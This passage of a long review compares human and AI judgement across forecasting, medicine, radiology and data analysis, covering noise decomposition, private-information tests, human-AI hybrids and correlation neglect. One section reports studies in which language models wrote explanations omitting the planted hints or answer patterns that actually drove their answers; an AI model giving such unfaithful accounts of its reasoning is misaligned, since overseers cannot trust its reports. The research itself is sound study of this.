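Weller and Barkett's second test used 600 German loan applications. The five models matched the dataset's "good" and "bad" credit labels only 44% to 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But their errors were very different. DeepSeek-v3.2 called 5.5% of applicants good, while GPT-5.4-mini called 68% good. Random inconsistency cannot explain much of this difference, because regressions on the cues predicted each model's decisions very well. Differences in how the models weighted the cues, and in their thresholds for calling an applicant good, are more likely explanations.

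The labels may also be part of the problem. Weller and Barkett treat them as the bank's past decisions and warn that these may include discrimination by sex or nationality. But the statistician Ulrike Grömping, who published a corrected version of the dataset in 2019, says the label records whether the borrower kept to the credit contract. If she is right, the study compared the models with borrowers' behaviour rather than loan officers' policy, and the weight on sex or nationality does not show how the officers decided.

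### Bias, information and noise

The lens model requires a list of cues, which is hard to produce for a question such as whether a government will fall by June. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduced a model that requires only probability forecasts and outcomes. It attributes differences in accuracy to bias, information and noise. Bias is a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is how much the forecasts vary with outcomes, and noise is variation unrelated to outcomes.

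Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin tossed twice. The forecaster has to give the probability of two heads, which is 25% without further information.

- A forecaster who learns the first toss says 0% after tails and 50% after heads. These forecasts vary because of information.
- A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and learns nothing, always says 36%. This is bias.
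- A forecaster who hears about an unrelated toss, and mistakes it for the first one, also says 0% or 50%. These forecasts vary because of noise.

The average Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.125 for the informed forecaster, 0.20 for the biased one and 0.25 for the noisy one. Always forecasting 25% would score 0.19. The informed and noisy forecasters give the same two answers equally often, so they can be told apart only by comparing their forecasts with the outcomes.

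For real questions, the model assumes that an event happens when a hidden quantity *Z*\* is above zero. *Z*\* is the sum of everything relevant to the event, and has a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Each forecaster has an imperfect version of it, *Z*. Then

- bias is the mean of *Z* minus the mean of *Z*\*,
- information, γ, is the covariance of *Z* and *Z*\*, from 0 (no information) to 1 (complete information),
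- noise is the variance of *Z* minus γ.

The forecaster reports a probability of Φ(*Z* / √(1 − γ)), where Φ converts a value on the normal scale into a probability. This is the best forecast for someone with no bias or noise, so the model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise.

To compare two groups, researchers estimate all three quantities for each, then replace one group's values with the other's one at a time and calculate how each replacement changes the expected Brier score. The effect of each replacement depends on the order. In the lens example, making the doctor consistent added 0.225 to the correlation when done before matching the weights and 0.25 when done after. Satopää and colleagues average over all six possible orders to avoid choosing one arbitrarily.

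They applied the model to a US intelligence forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. A month before the outcome was known, untrained individuals had an average Brier score of 0.19, and teams of "superforecasters", chosen from the top 2% of the previous year's participants, scored 0.08. The model attributes about half of the improvement to less noise, a third to less bias and the rest to more information. The organisers had also trained some forecasters to avoid biases such as ignoring base rates. The training improved individuals' forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise, which suggests that a remedy's success is weak evidence that its designers had identified the cause.

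The same calculation can compare people with AI if both answer enough questions. So far, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) has used it to compare AI with AI. The paper compares an untrained language model with versions trained using different scoring rules as rewards. The version rewarded with the Brier score improved mainly through information. A comparatively large share of the logarithmic-score version's improvement came from lower noise. Some other versions became noisier.

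"Noise" in this model is broader than inconsistency in the lens model. Suppose an AI raises its forecast whenever an article uses the word "crisis", even though the word has no predictive value. The AI will give the same answer on every run, but the model will classify the variation caused by the word as noise. It also treats overconfidence as noise. So if an AI is noisier than people, averaging several runs may not fix this. Averaging different people's forecasts is more promising. In a follow-up, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise.

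People and AI may also share biases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between the biases of human forecasters and language models across five categories of question, and concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data. With only five categories, a standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.05 to 0.99, so the evidence for a shared bias is much weaker than 0.87 suggests.

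### Testing for private information

The two arms of a comparison can have the same amount of information but differ in what it covers. A doctor may have learned something valuable at the bedside that the algorithm never received, and still be less accurate overall because they combined it badly with the other evidence.

Alur and colleagues devised a test for this kind of private information:

1. Pair up cases that look identical to the algorithm.
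2. Within each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two human predictions, and repeat this for the whole dataset many times.
3. Compare the human's actual accuracy with the accuracy after the swaps.

If the person knows only what the algorithm knows, they have no basis for matching a prediction to one case in the pair rather than the other, so swapping the two predictions should not change accuracy on average. If swapping reliably lowers accuracy, the person must have been distinguishing between cases that the algorithm could not tell apart. The test does not require a model of how the person thinks or even a specific algorithm, because the result applies to any algorithm limited to the same data.

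The hospital data covered 3,617 patients with bleeding in the gut at three US hospitals. Alur and colleagues treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return within 30 days after going home. They then formed 1,000 pairs of patients, each pair with identical values on all nine facts used in the Glasgow-Blatchford Score.

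A swap changes the number of errors only if the doctors admitted one patient and not the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. That was true of 44 pairs, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them. If they had known only the nine facts, they would have been right in about 22, and the chance of getting 42 or more right would have been less than one in a billion. The published *p*-value is only "<.001" because Alur and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds of swaps, which cannot produce a value smaller than about 1 in 1,000.

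The doctors therefore appeared to know something useful, even though simple cut-offs on the score were more accurate overall. Alur and colleagues suggest the example of blood-thinning drugs, which are not part of the score but which a doctor can ask about. But the test does not show what the doctors knew, and some of it may have been elsewhere in the hospital record, so an AI that read the whole record might have removed much of their advantage. To test that, researchers would have to match patients on far more than nine facts, and few patients would then have an exact match.

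Admission may also have affected the outcome. Urgent treatment in hospital counts as a bad outcome, and only admitted patients can receive it during that visit. If two patients had the same hidden bleed and the doctors admitted one at random, the admitted patient would be more likely to get treatment, and it would look as if the doctors had known about the bleed. Alur and colleagues reduced this problem by counting patients who came back. They also note that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually chose the treatment, and acknowledge that the test does not account for decisions that change outcomes.

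Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, turn the test into a way of improving predictions. They look for groups of cases within which no algorithm of a given type can usefully separate good outcomes from bad. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), a version of the same work, explains that the cases in a group need not be identical, only effectively the same for prediction. The method therefore doesn't need exact pairs, which are scarce.

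Suppose the algorithms give everyone in one group a 40% risk. If 60% of the patients doctors admit have bad outcomes, compared with 20% of those they send home, the doctor's decision can refine the forecast to 60% or 20%. If the doctor's decision adds nothing in another group, the hospital can ignore it there. Alur and his co-authors found that algorithms often predicted better than people on average, but human judgement improved predictions for particular cases, which could be identified in advance.

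### Unseen evidence or error?

Doctors may know things an algorithm does not and still make avoidable mistakes, so showing that they have private information does not show that it justifies their disagreements with the algorithm. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the doctor Ziad Obermeyer tried to separate private information from mistakes in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), a study of how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack.

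Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained an algorithm on patients whom doctors had tested, and used it to estimate everyone's risk. When doctors tested patients whom the algorithm rated as low-risk, the results showed who was right, and these patients rarely benefited. High-risk patients whom doctors did not test had no results to check, which is the selective labels problem, and the doctor might have had a good reason that was missing from the record. So they checked what happened to these patients afterwards. If the doctors had known that the patients were safe, few should have come to harm, but many later had serious problems, including heart attacks and death.

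The doctors may still have been right not to test some of those patients, who may have been too frail for treatment and so would not have benefited from a test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer addressed this by comparing shifts when doctors tested more patients with shifts when they tested fewer, much as Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient and strict judges. Frail patients should have been about equally common on both. High-risk patients who arrived on the shifts with more testing did better, which suggests that doctors on the other shifts were missing people whom a test would have helped. The comparison would be misleading if doctors on the shifts with more testing also gave better care in other ways.

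Doctors were therefore testing too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. Changing the threshold for testing cannot fix both errors, since testing more people would reduce one and worsen the other. Financial incentives or fear of lawsuits might explain too much testing, but they do not easily explain both errors. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found signs that doctors weighed the evidence badly, relying on too simple a picture of risk and overemphasizing typical symptoms such as chest pain.

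### Changing the evidence

The most direct way to find out whether a piece of evidence causes a disagreement is to add, remove or alter it and rerun both analyses. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 20% of patients, and the doctor has nursing notes that the AI lacks. If the AI gets the notes and disagreement falls to 12%, the notes seem to account for 8 of the 20 percentage points. The researcher should also give the AI irrelevant notes of the same length, since a longer prompt can change a model's answers by itself.

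The human and AI arms need the same change, because they may respond differently. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) had language models predict the next values in a series of numbers, a task from an earlier experiment with people. People tend to expect high or low values to last longer than they do. Smaller models made the same mistake, while large ones came close to the ideal forecast. Explaining how the series worked had made no difference to people's forecasts, but it made the models' forecasts more like people's biased ones. A researcher who tested only the models might have concluded that the explanation was causing the bias in both models and people.

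Changing the evidence can sometimes rule out a cause. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) varied the order of information and the photograph in disability assessments, and gave them to human experts and language models. The experts recommended benefits slightly more often than the models in every arrangement. The gap was small and of borderline statistical significance. If it is real, neither the order nor the photograph explains it, but the experts may have applied a more generous threshold.

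In image recognition, researchers can remove one kind of detail at a time. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) found that blurring away fine detail made models behave more like people, so the models' use of that detail must have been part of the original difference. The ship experiment made a similar intervention by removing the AIS feed from both arms, though with only one ship.

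Researchers can sometimes only compare people who used a piece of evidence with people who didn't, which can be misleading. In CheXthought, readers who mentioned the patient's history or symptoms matched the original hospital report 29.4% of the time, compared with 24.9% for readers who did not. When Sharma and colleagues compared readers of the same X-ray, the advantage shrank to 1.4 percentage points, so most of the original gap came from differences between the X-rays. Even the smaller figure may be too high, because readers who mention the history may also be more careful in general.

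### Can people and AI explain their own answers?

Asking each arm for its reasons is much easier, but people are often wrong about theirs. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

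Even experienced people can misdescribe how they weigh evidence. Doherty and colleagues describe a study of academic salaries in which 40 university staff assigned salaries to colleagues from written profiles and stated how much weight they gave each factor. For all 40, weights from a regression were better than the stated weights at predicting salaries left out of the regression. In another study, union and management negotiators from Dow Chemical re-enacted a bitter strike. Their descriptions of their own priorities did not closely match how they rated possible contracts, and they understood their opponents' priorities poorly, despite years of bargaining with them.

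People are better at recognising their own policy than at describing it. Accounting students rated 160 job offers, and 11 of them later returned and tried to identify the weights implied by their own ratings in a list covering 40 students. Seven succeeded, though each had only a 1 in 40 chance of guessing correctly. A researcher may therefore learn more by showing a doctor the weights implied by their past decisions than by asking an open question.

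Language models now write out reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not be a reliable record of how they reached the answer. Weller and Barkett cite evidence of this, including a study in which Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

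Later models trained specifically on reasoning are better at this, but far from reliable. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted hints into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The method, which compares a model's written reasons with a cause the researchers planted, still applies.

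Sharma and colleagues asked three radiologists to rate reasoning about 300 X-rays without knowing who had written it. The radiologists rated qualities such as factual accuracy and whether the findings supported the conclusion. Human readers' reasoning scored 4.81 out of 5, and three AI models' reasoning scored between 3.89 and 4.14. However, a model or a human reader could score 5 on every quality with an argument that had no influence on their answer.

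Stated reasons are still useful for deciding what to test. Suppose the emergency doctor says they didn't order the test because the man with chest pain was only 34. Some weeks later, a researcher can show the doctor a disguised copy of the record with the age changed to 64, and run both versions through the software. If the doctor now orders the test and the software flags both versions, that is some evidence for the doctor's explanation. Because the doctor might have changed their mind anyway, the researcher needs many such pairs, and some copies where the age stays the same.

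## Why a person with AI differs from both

When a doctor sees a program's diagnosis before settling on their own, the result is a third opinion, which can be worse than what either the doctor or the program would have reached alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and hybrids of the two. It measured each gap in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Hybrids did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone in the same experiment by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

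Whether a hybrid gained or lost depended largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Hybrids outperformed both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where it was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface for several tasks and an AI that was equally accurate on each. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the hybrid 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the hybrid 90%.

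One possible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own answer over the AI's. In more than 95% of the hybrids, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision, so the result depended heavily on that skill. Vaccaro and colleagues propose this explanation, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to hybrids, because the baseline is whichever of the person or the AI scored higher, partly by luck. Luck matters most when the two score about the same, so it probably doesn't explain a loss as large as 0.54.

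### Newer AI, similar results

The 106 experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and most tested older systems that classify or predict, not generative AI. About 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose among fixed options, and about 10% from tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. Hybrids did better on the creation tasks, with an average gain of 0.19 over the better of the person and the AI working alone, but the gain could be due to chance.

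The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and by late October had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Hybrids did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Without the outlying experiments, the shortfall was 0.20.

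Generative AI therefore doesn't seem to have removed the problem, though the second figure rests on only 171 results from 54 experiments, because most studies didn't test AI alone. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it will tend to leave out the newest models. The researchers checked the agents' work on 30 papers at each stage, but may have missed some mistakes. Hybrids did better in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

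The experiments may also understate what practice could achieve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that few gave participants much chance to learn how reliable the AI was, for example by telling them the right answers. Experiments that gave this feedback had somewhat better hybrid results. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with gains when participants also got feedback, and with losses when they did not. These comparisons are also between different experiments, so they do not establish that feedback caused the gains.

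The physician Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues went further, arguing in *JAMA* in August that a supervising doctor may make AI less accurate, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). They make one exception for radiology, where they think doctors and AI still work best together. Their case relies partly on the 2024 meta-analysis and on Goh's trial, which cannot show whether doctors overruled good answers from GPT-4. Two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care.

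### Combining two opinions correctly

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what a perfect hybrid would do. It is simplest in odds, where 80% is 4 to 1:

final odds = starting odds × *L*(person) × *L*(AI | person).

*L*(person) is how many times more likely the person's evidence is if the patient has the disease than if the patient does not. *L*(AI | person) is the same ratio for the AI's answer, given what the person already knows.

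Suppose a patient has an even chance of having a disease, and a radiologist and an AI each have evidence that multiplies the odds by 4. Either piece of evidence alone makes the probability of disease 80%. If the two are independent, the odds become 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is 94%. If both come from the same faint shadow on the scan, the AI's answer adds nothing to the radiologist's, so *L*(AI | person) is 1 and the probability is still 80%. A radiologist who says 94% in that case has counted the shadow twice, a mistake called correlation neglect, and puts the chance of being wrong at 6% when it is 20%.

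The correct combined estimate can also be far outside the range of the two opinions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. A doctor who averaged the two 6.5% estimates would badly underestimate the risk, unless the AI's flag merely repeated the doctor's, in which case 6.5% would be right.

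To tell these situations apart, the person needs to know not only the two answers but also how much of the AI's evidence they have already used, which a probability alone doesn't show.

### How radiologists used AI predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper revised in August, compared radiologists with this ideal. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Each reading took place under one of four conditions:

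- the X-ray alone,
- the X-ray with the AI's predictions,
- the X-ray with the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results),
- the X-ray with both.

The radiologists gave a probability for each abnormality and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier that used only the X-ray. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

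Most participants (159) saw each patient once. Another 33 read every patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read each X-ray first without the AI and later with it. In the last two groups, the researchers could compare the same radiologist's opinions of the same patient with and without the AI.

CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85. A formula that combined a radiologist's unaided estimate with the AI's would have raised this to 0.88. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the reference standard. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, brought them 4% closer to that standard.

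The panel that set the standard also had the clinical history, which may have made the history look more useful than it was. The panel members were radiologists too, and may have shared some of the participants' mistakes, which would make the AI's advice look less useful. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with several other standards, but those also relied on radiologists' opinions.

The average effect was roughly zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI gave a very low probability of an abnormality and reduced it when the AI gave a middling one. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would not have lost accuracy this way, because they could have ignored an uninformative prediction.

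To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(*L* for the AI) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own evidence).

A perfect combiner has *b* = *d* = 1 and calculates *L* for the AI given their own evidence. The radiologists had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight. The model also fitted their answers much better under the assumption that they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same image.

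In the shadow example, these two mistakes nearly cancel. A radiologist with the estimated weights would reach odds of 4^(0.26 + 0.88), or about 4.9 to 1, which is 83%. That is close to the correct 80% if both opinions rest on the same shadow, but well below the correct 94% if they are independent. Persuading this radiologist only to give the AI more weight would improve the estimate when the evidence is independent, but worsen the double counting when it is shared.

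Giving the AI's opinion too little weight cannot explain the harm by itself, because it still moves a person in the right direction, though not far enough. Correlation neglect can move them in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have an abnormality, a radiologist puts one patient at 60%, and the AI says 40%. Since 40% is above the usual rate, a radiologist who treats it as new evidence will raise their estimate, to about 65% with the weights above. But if both opinions rest almost entirely on the same shadow, the AI's lower figure is a reason to lower the estimate. Agarwal and colleagues found that when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities on average with it than without it, although the correct adjustment was downward.

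They also used the model to predict whether the AI would help or harm each reading, given double counting. The radiologists' average error fell by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the 25% of readings where the model predicted help. It rose by 0.042 in the 23% where the model predicted harm, and by 0.032 in the rest, where the effect could go either way. Weighted by their shares, these changes nearly cancel.

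This is good evidence for correlation neglect, but the researchers did not register the model in advance. The weights are also averages, and about 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. The AI was an old classifier that gave only probabilities. A system that described what it found in the image might have made the overlap easier to notice.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read each X-ray for one type of abnormality, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. Even when missing an abnormality was extremely costly, the best policy involved a radiologist for only 51% of X-rays, and for most of those the radiologist worked without the AI. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would have assigned many more X-rays to a radiologist with AI. This is hard to reconcile with the exception that Emanuel and colleagues make for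 radiology.

### New information minus distortion

Amin and colleagues express the effect of AI help as the difference between two quantities:

reduction in error = value of the new information − cost of misusing it.

Whether AI help does harm depends on two quantities. The first is how much a perfect combiner would gain by adding the AI's answer to what the person already knows. The second, if squared error is the measure, is the average squared distance between the person's estimate with AI help and the perfect combiner's estimate. AI help does harm whenever the second is larger. A very accurate AI can therefore be of little use as an assistant if most of its accuracy comes from evidence the person already has.

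To study correlation neglect, they treat the person's and the AI's evidence as two collections of small clues, some of which appear in both. Suppose someone has to estimate a number, such as a patient's blood pressure next month, and a guess with no evidence has an average squared error of 1. Let *h* and *a* be the strength of the person's and the AI's evidence, and λ the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Someone who treats all the AI's clues as new has an average squared error of

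1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*², where *T* = 1 + *h* + *a*.

The first term is what the error would be if no clues overlapped, and the second is how much the overlap adds to it. The table applies the model to a person with *h* = 1 who already has two-thirds of the AI's clues.

| Strength of the AI's evidence (*a*) | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, double counting | Perfect combiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
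| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.25 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.465 | 0.432 |

The weak AI makes the person perform slightly worse, because the gain of 0.017 from its new information is smaller than the loss of 0.024 from double counting. With an AI as strong as the person, the hybrid does better than either alone, which is called complementarity. With a somewhat stronger AI, the hybrid still does better than the person but worse than the AI alone. In this example, the hybrid is the best choice only when *a* is between about 0.67 and 1.11, a fairly narrow range.

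The range depends on the overlap. If the person has less than half of the AI's clues, even a weak AI helps. With this person, if the overlap is above 75%, the hybrid is never the best of the three. Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone eventually wins as AI improves, but they assume people never learn to allow for the overlap. The perfect combiner in the table does better than the AI in every row.

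The model fits the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found in tasks where AI was stronger than people. It could also account for the gains where people were stronger, if the overlap in those tasks was modest, but nobody has measured that overlap. The person in the model gives the AI full weight, while the radiologists gave it about a quarter. A lower weight would reduce both the harm from double counting and the benefit from new clues.

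### Under-use and automation bias

Under-use means giving the AI too little weight, as most of the radiologists did. Automation bias is the opposite problem, accepting the AI's output without enough scrutiny. Agarwal and colleagues define it more narrowly, as giving the AI's evidence more weight than one's own (*b* greater than *d*).

The same person can make both kinds of error. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 70. The doctor can't tell which 70, and adopts the AI's answer in 40 of the 100, chosen more or less at random. On average, 28 of those changes will be right and 12 wrong. In the other 60 cases, the doctor's own answer will be right 18 times and wrong 42 times. The doctor is then right in 46 cases, but would have been right in 70 by always following the AI. The 12 errors look like automation bias and the 42 look like under-use, but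 both come from being unable to tell when the AI is right.

Experts who already have their own view seem most likely to under-use AI. According to epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues report that people showed some aversion to algorithms in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice, most strongly when they had a lot of expertise. People can under-use AI even when they don't openly distrust it. Agarwal's radiologists saw the AI's accuracy figures and 50 example cases before they started. Only 16% later said they thought it was inaccurate, yet the radiologists still gave it too little weight.

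Automation bias is more likely when a person has no firm answer of their own, or when checking the AI's answer takes a lot of work. Both can apply to experts who are outside their specialty or short of time. Cusacovich's trial found only weak signs of automation bias among doctors. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that lay people answering hard questions tended to use AI suggestions as a shortcut when the task was tedious. These participants also tended to fix on the AI's first suggestion and discount its second, even when the second was right.

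People who use AI can reject correct advice or accept wrong advice. These problems call for different remedies, and an interface that encourages people to question the AI could lead them to reject more correct advice. Researchers therefore need to count both kinds of error.

### Can close collaboration do better than AI alone?

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports hopeful results for a few people. Ming put 78 adults into teams of three and gave 14 of the 26 teams a language model. Each team considered 10 questions from a prediction market, where people bet real money on future events, and each member entered their own probabilities. Ming scored these probabilities with the Brier score multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% scores 25.

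Ming then sorted the people who had AI by how they had worked with it.

| Group | People | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Worked closely with the AI, exchanging ideas and challenges | 9 | 3.8 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Had no AI | 35 | 14.7 |

The two best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 4.6 alone, and the market scored 3.5. The nine close collaborators did slightly better than the best models and slightly worse than the market, although Ming writes that they "matched or exceeded" it. These collaborators scored higher than other AI users on tests of intellectual humility, curiosity and taking other people's perspectives. General cognitive ability predicted accuracy among people without AI, but not among those with it.

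The lead of 0.8 points over the best models is weak evidence. Even against the average of all four models, which was 5.5, the difference could be due to chance (*p* = .06). The nine people may have come from as few as three teams, and teammates who discuss the same questions do not produce independent forecasts. Each team answered 10 questions while the models answered all 30, so some people may have had an easier set. Ming also sorted people afterwards instead of assigning them a way of working, so the study cannot show that working closely with AI made anyone more accurate, because those nine might have been good forecasters anyway.

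Other details in the data are puzzling. People who mostly adopted the AI's answer had an error of 10.4, but even the weakest model's error was only 7.1, so they can't simply have been copying. The 95% interval for people without AI is only 14.4 to 15.0, so individual scores differed by about a point. With 10 questions each, chance alone should have produced differences of several points. Ming calls the study a pilot and is preparing a larger one.

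The average error for all 42 people who had AI was about 13.6, close to the 14.7 for people without it and far worse than any of the models. Hybrids as a whole therefore did slightly better than people alone and much worse than AI alone, which is similar to Vaccaro's result.

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 lay people on a wider range of tasks, including reading long documents, checking facts and detecting deception. On 122 questions where the AI's confidence was low, people alone were right 28.4% of the time and the AI alone 37.7%. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, they were right 38.3% of the time.

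The assisted people led the AI by two responses out of 366. When the researchers took a majority vote on each question, the assisted people got 47 questions right and the AI 46. The study also reports a statistical model in which assisted people had 2.7 times the AI's odds of being right, but the raw accuracies give an odds ratio barely above 1, and the effect was not significant for majority votes. These results suggest that the two were about equally accurate.

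Most of the improvement came from adopting the AI's correct suggestions. Its help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions it got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The AI got 37.7% of the questions right, and those questions accounted for about two-thirds of the overall improvement. Xu and colleagues interpret this pattern as over-reliance, but if people had given up correct answers for the AI's mistakes, their accuracy would have fallen on the questions it got wrong, and it did not.

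The assisted people's answers also differed from the AI's. The published figures imply that in about 56 of the 366 responses only the person was right, and in about 54 only the AI was. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 53% of the time. On the full set of test questions, Xu and colleagues tried to get some of this benefit by using the human answer when the AI's confidence was low. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four questions in 952. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor predictor of which ones. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

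## When the evidence is a dataset

A dataset supports a general claim, such as that referees punish some players more than others, whereas a scan or a case file supports a conclusion about one person. Analysts can rarely check the general claim against a biopsy or a later event. Careful analysts can also reach different claims from the same data, because they have to make many choices, such as which records to drop and what to adjust for. A fork is a choice with two or more defensible options.

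Many-analyst studies measure how much forks matter by having separate teams test one hypothesis on one dataset. In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The data covered 2,053 players in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain and the 3,147 referees they had played under. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players, and the other nine did not.

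The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1 means the odds of a red card are the same for both groups. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. The analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise and peer ratings of the quality of their work did not explain the spread.

The split of 20 to nine exaggerates the disagreement. No team found a significant bias in the other direction, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, and a team can miss significance just because its method is less precise. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) pooled the results into an odds ratio of 1.24, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.11 to 1.39. It also estimated that, statistical uncertainty aside, the analyses differ with a standard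 deviation of 0.13 on the log scale. About 95% of their odds ratios would then fall between 0.96 and 1.60, so the choice of method could still decide whether a reader sees no bias or a substantial one.

### From many analysts to a multiverse

Two teams usually differ in several choices at once, so it is hard to tell which choice made their results differ. Multiverse analysis deals with this by running every combination of choices. For example, three ways of handling players with no skin-tone rating, four sets of control variables and two kinds of regression make 24 complete analyses, or specifications. The 12 that use logistic regression are otherwise identical to the 12 that use linear regression, so any average difference between the two groups comes from the regression. The human teams' logistic models tended to give larger effects than their linear ones, but the teams that chose logistic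 models may have differed in other ways too.

The share of specifications that support a hypothesis is not the probability that it is true. If all 12 logistic specifications support the hypothesis and none of the 12 linear ones do, the share is 50%. Adding a third kind of regression that nearly duplicates the logistic one raises it to 24 out of 36, or 67%, without any new evidence. The share also depends on who decides which options are defensible.

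### Dollars or shares

Many-analyst studies take a lot of work. A 2024 finance study led by Albert Menkveld involved 343 researchers and took about 27 person-years. Gao and Xiao ran a similar study, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), with 150 AI agents, which are language-model programs that write and run their own code. It cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

The agents, 100 running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6, had the same record of trades and price quotes from 2015 to 2024 for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Each agent worked alone on six questions about how the market had changed. Gao and Xiao isolated the agents because, in trial runs without isolation, agents had copied one another's work.

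One question was how trading volume had changed. The median estimate was growth of 5.8% a year, but the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points. To find out why, Gao and Xiao grouped the agents by the choices they had made and checked which grouping best separated the estimates. Agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Within each group, the middle half of the estimates spanned at most 0.25 points.

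This one fork explained 95% of the variance. Sixty agents counted shares. If the other 90 all used dollars, the variance due to the fork would be

0.6 × 0.4 × (6.1 + 4.6)² ≈ 27.5,

and every other difference between the agents could add only about 1.4.

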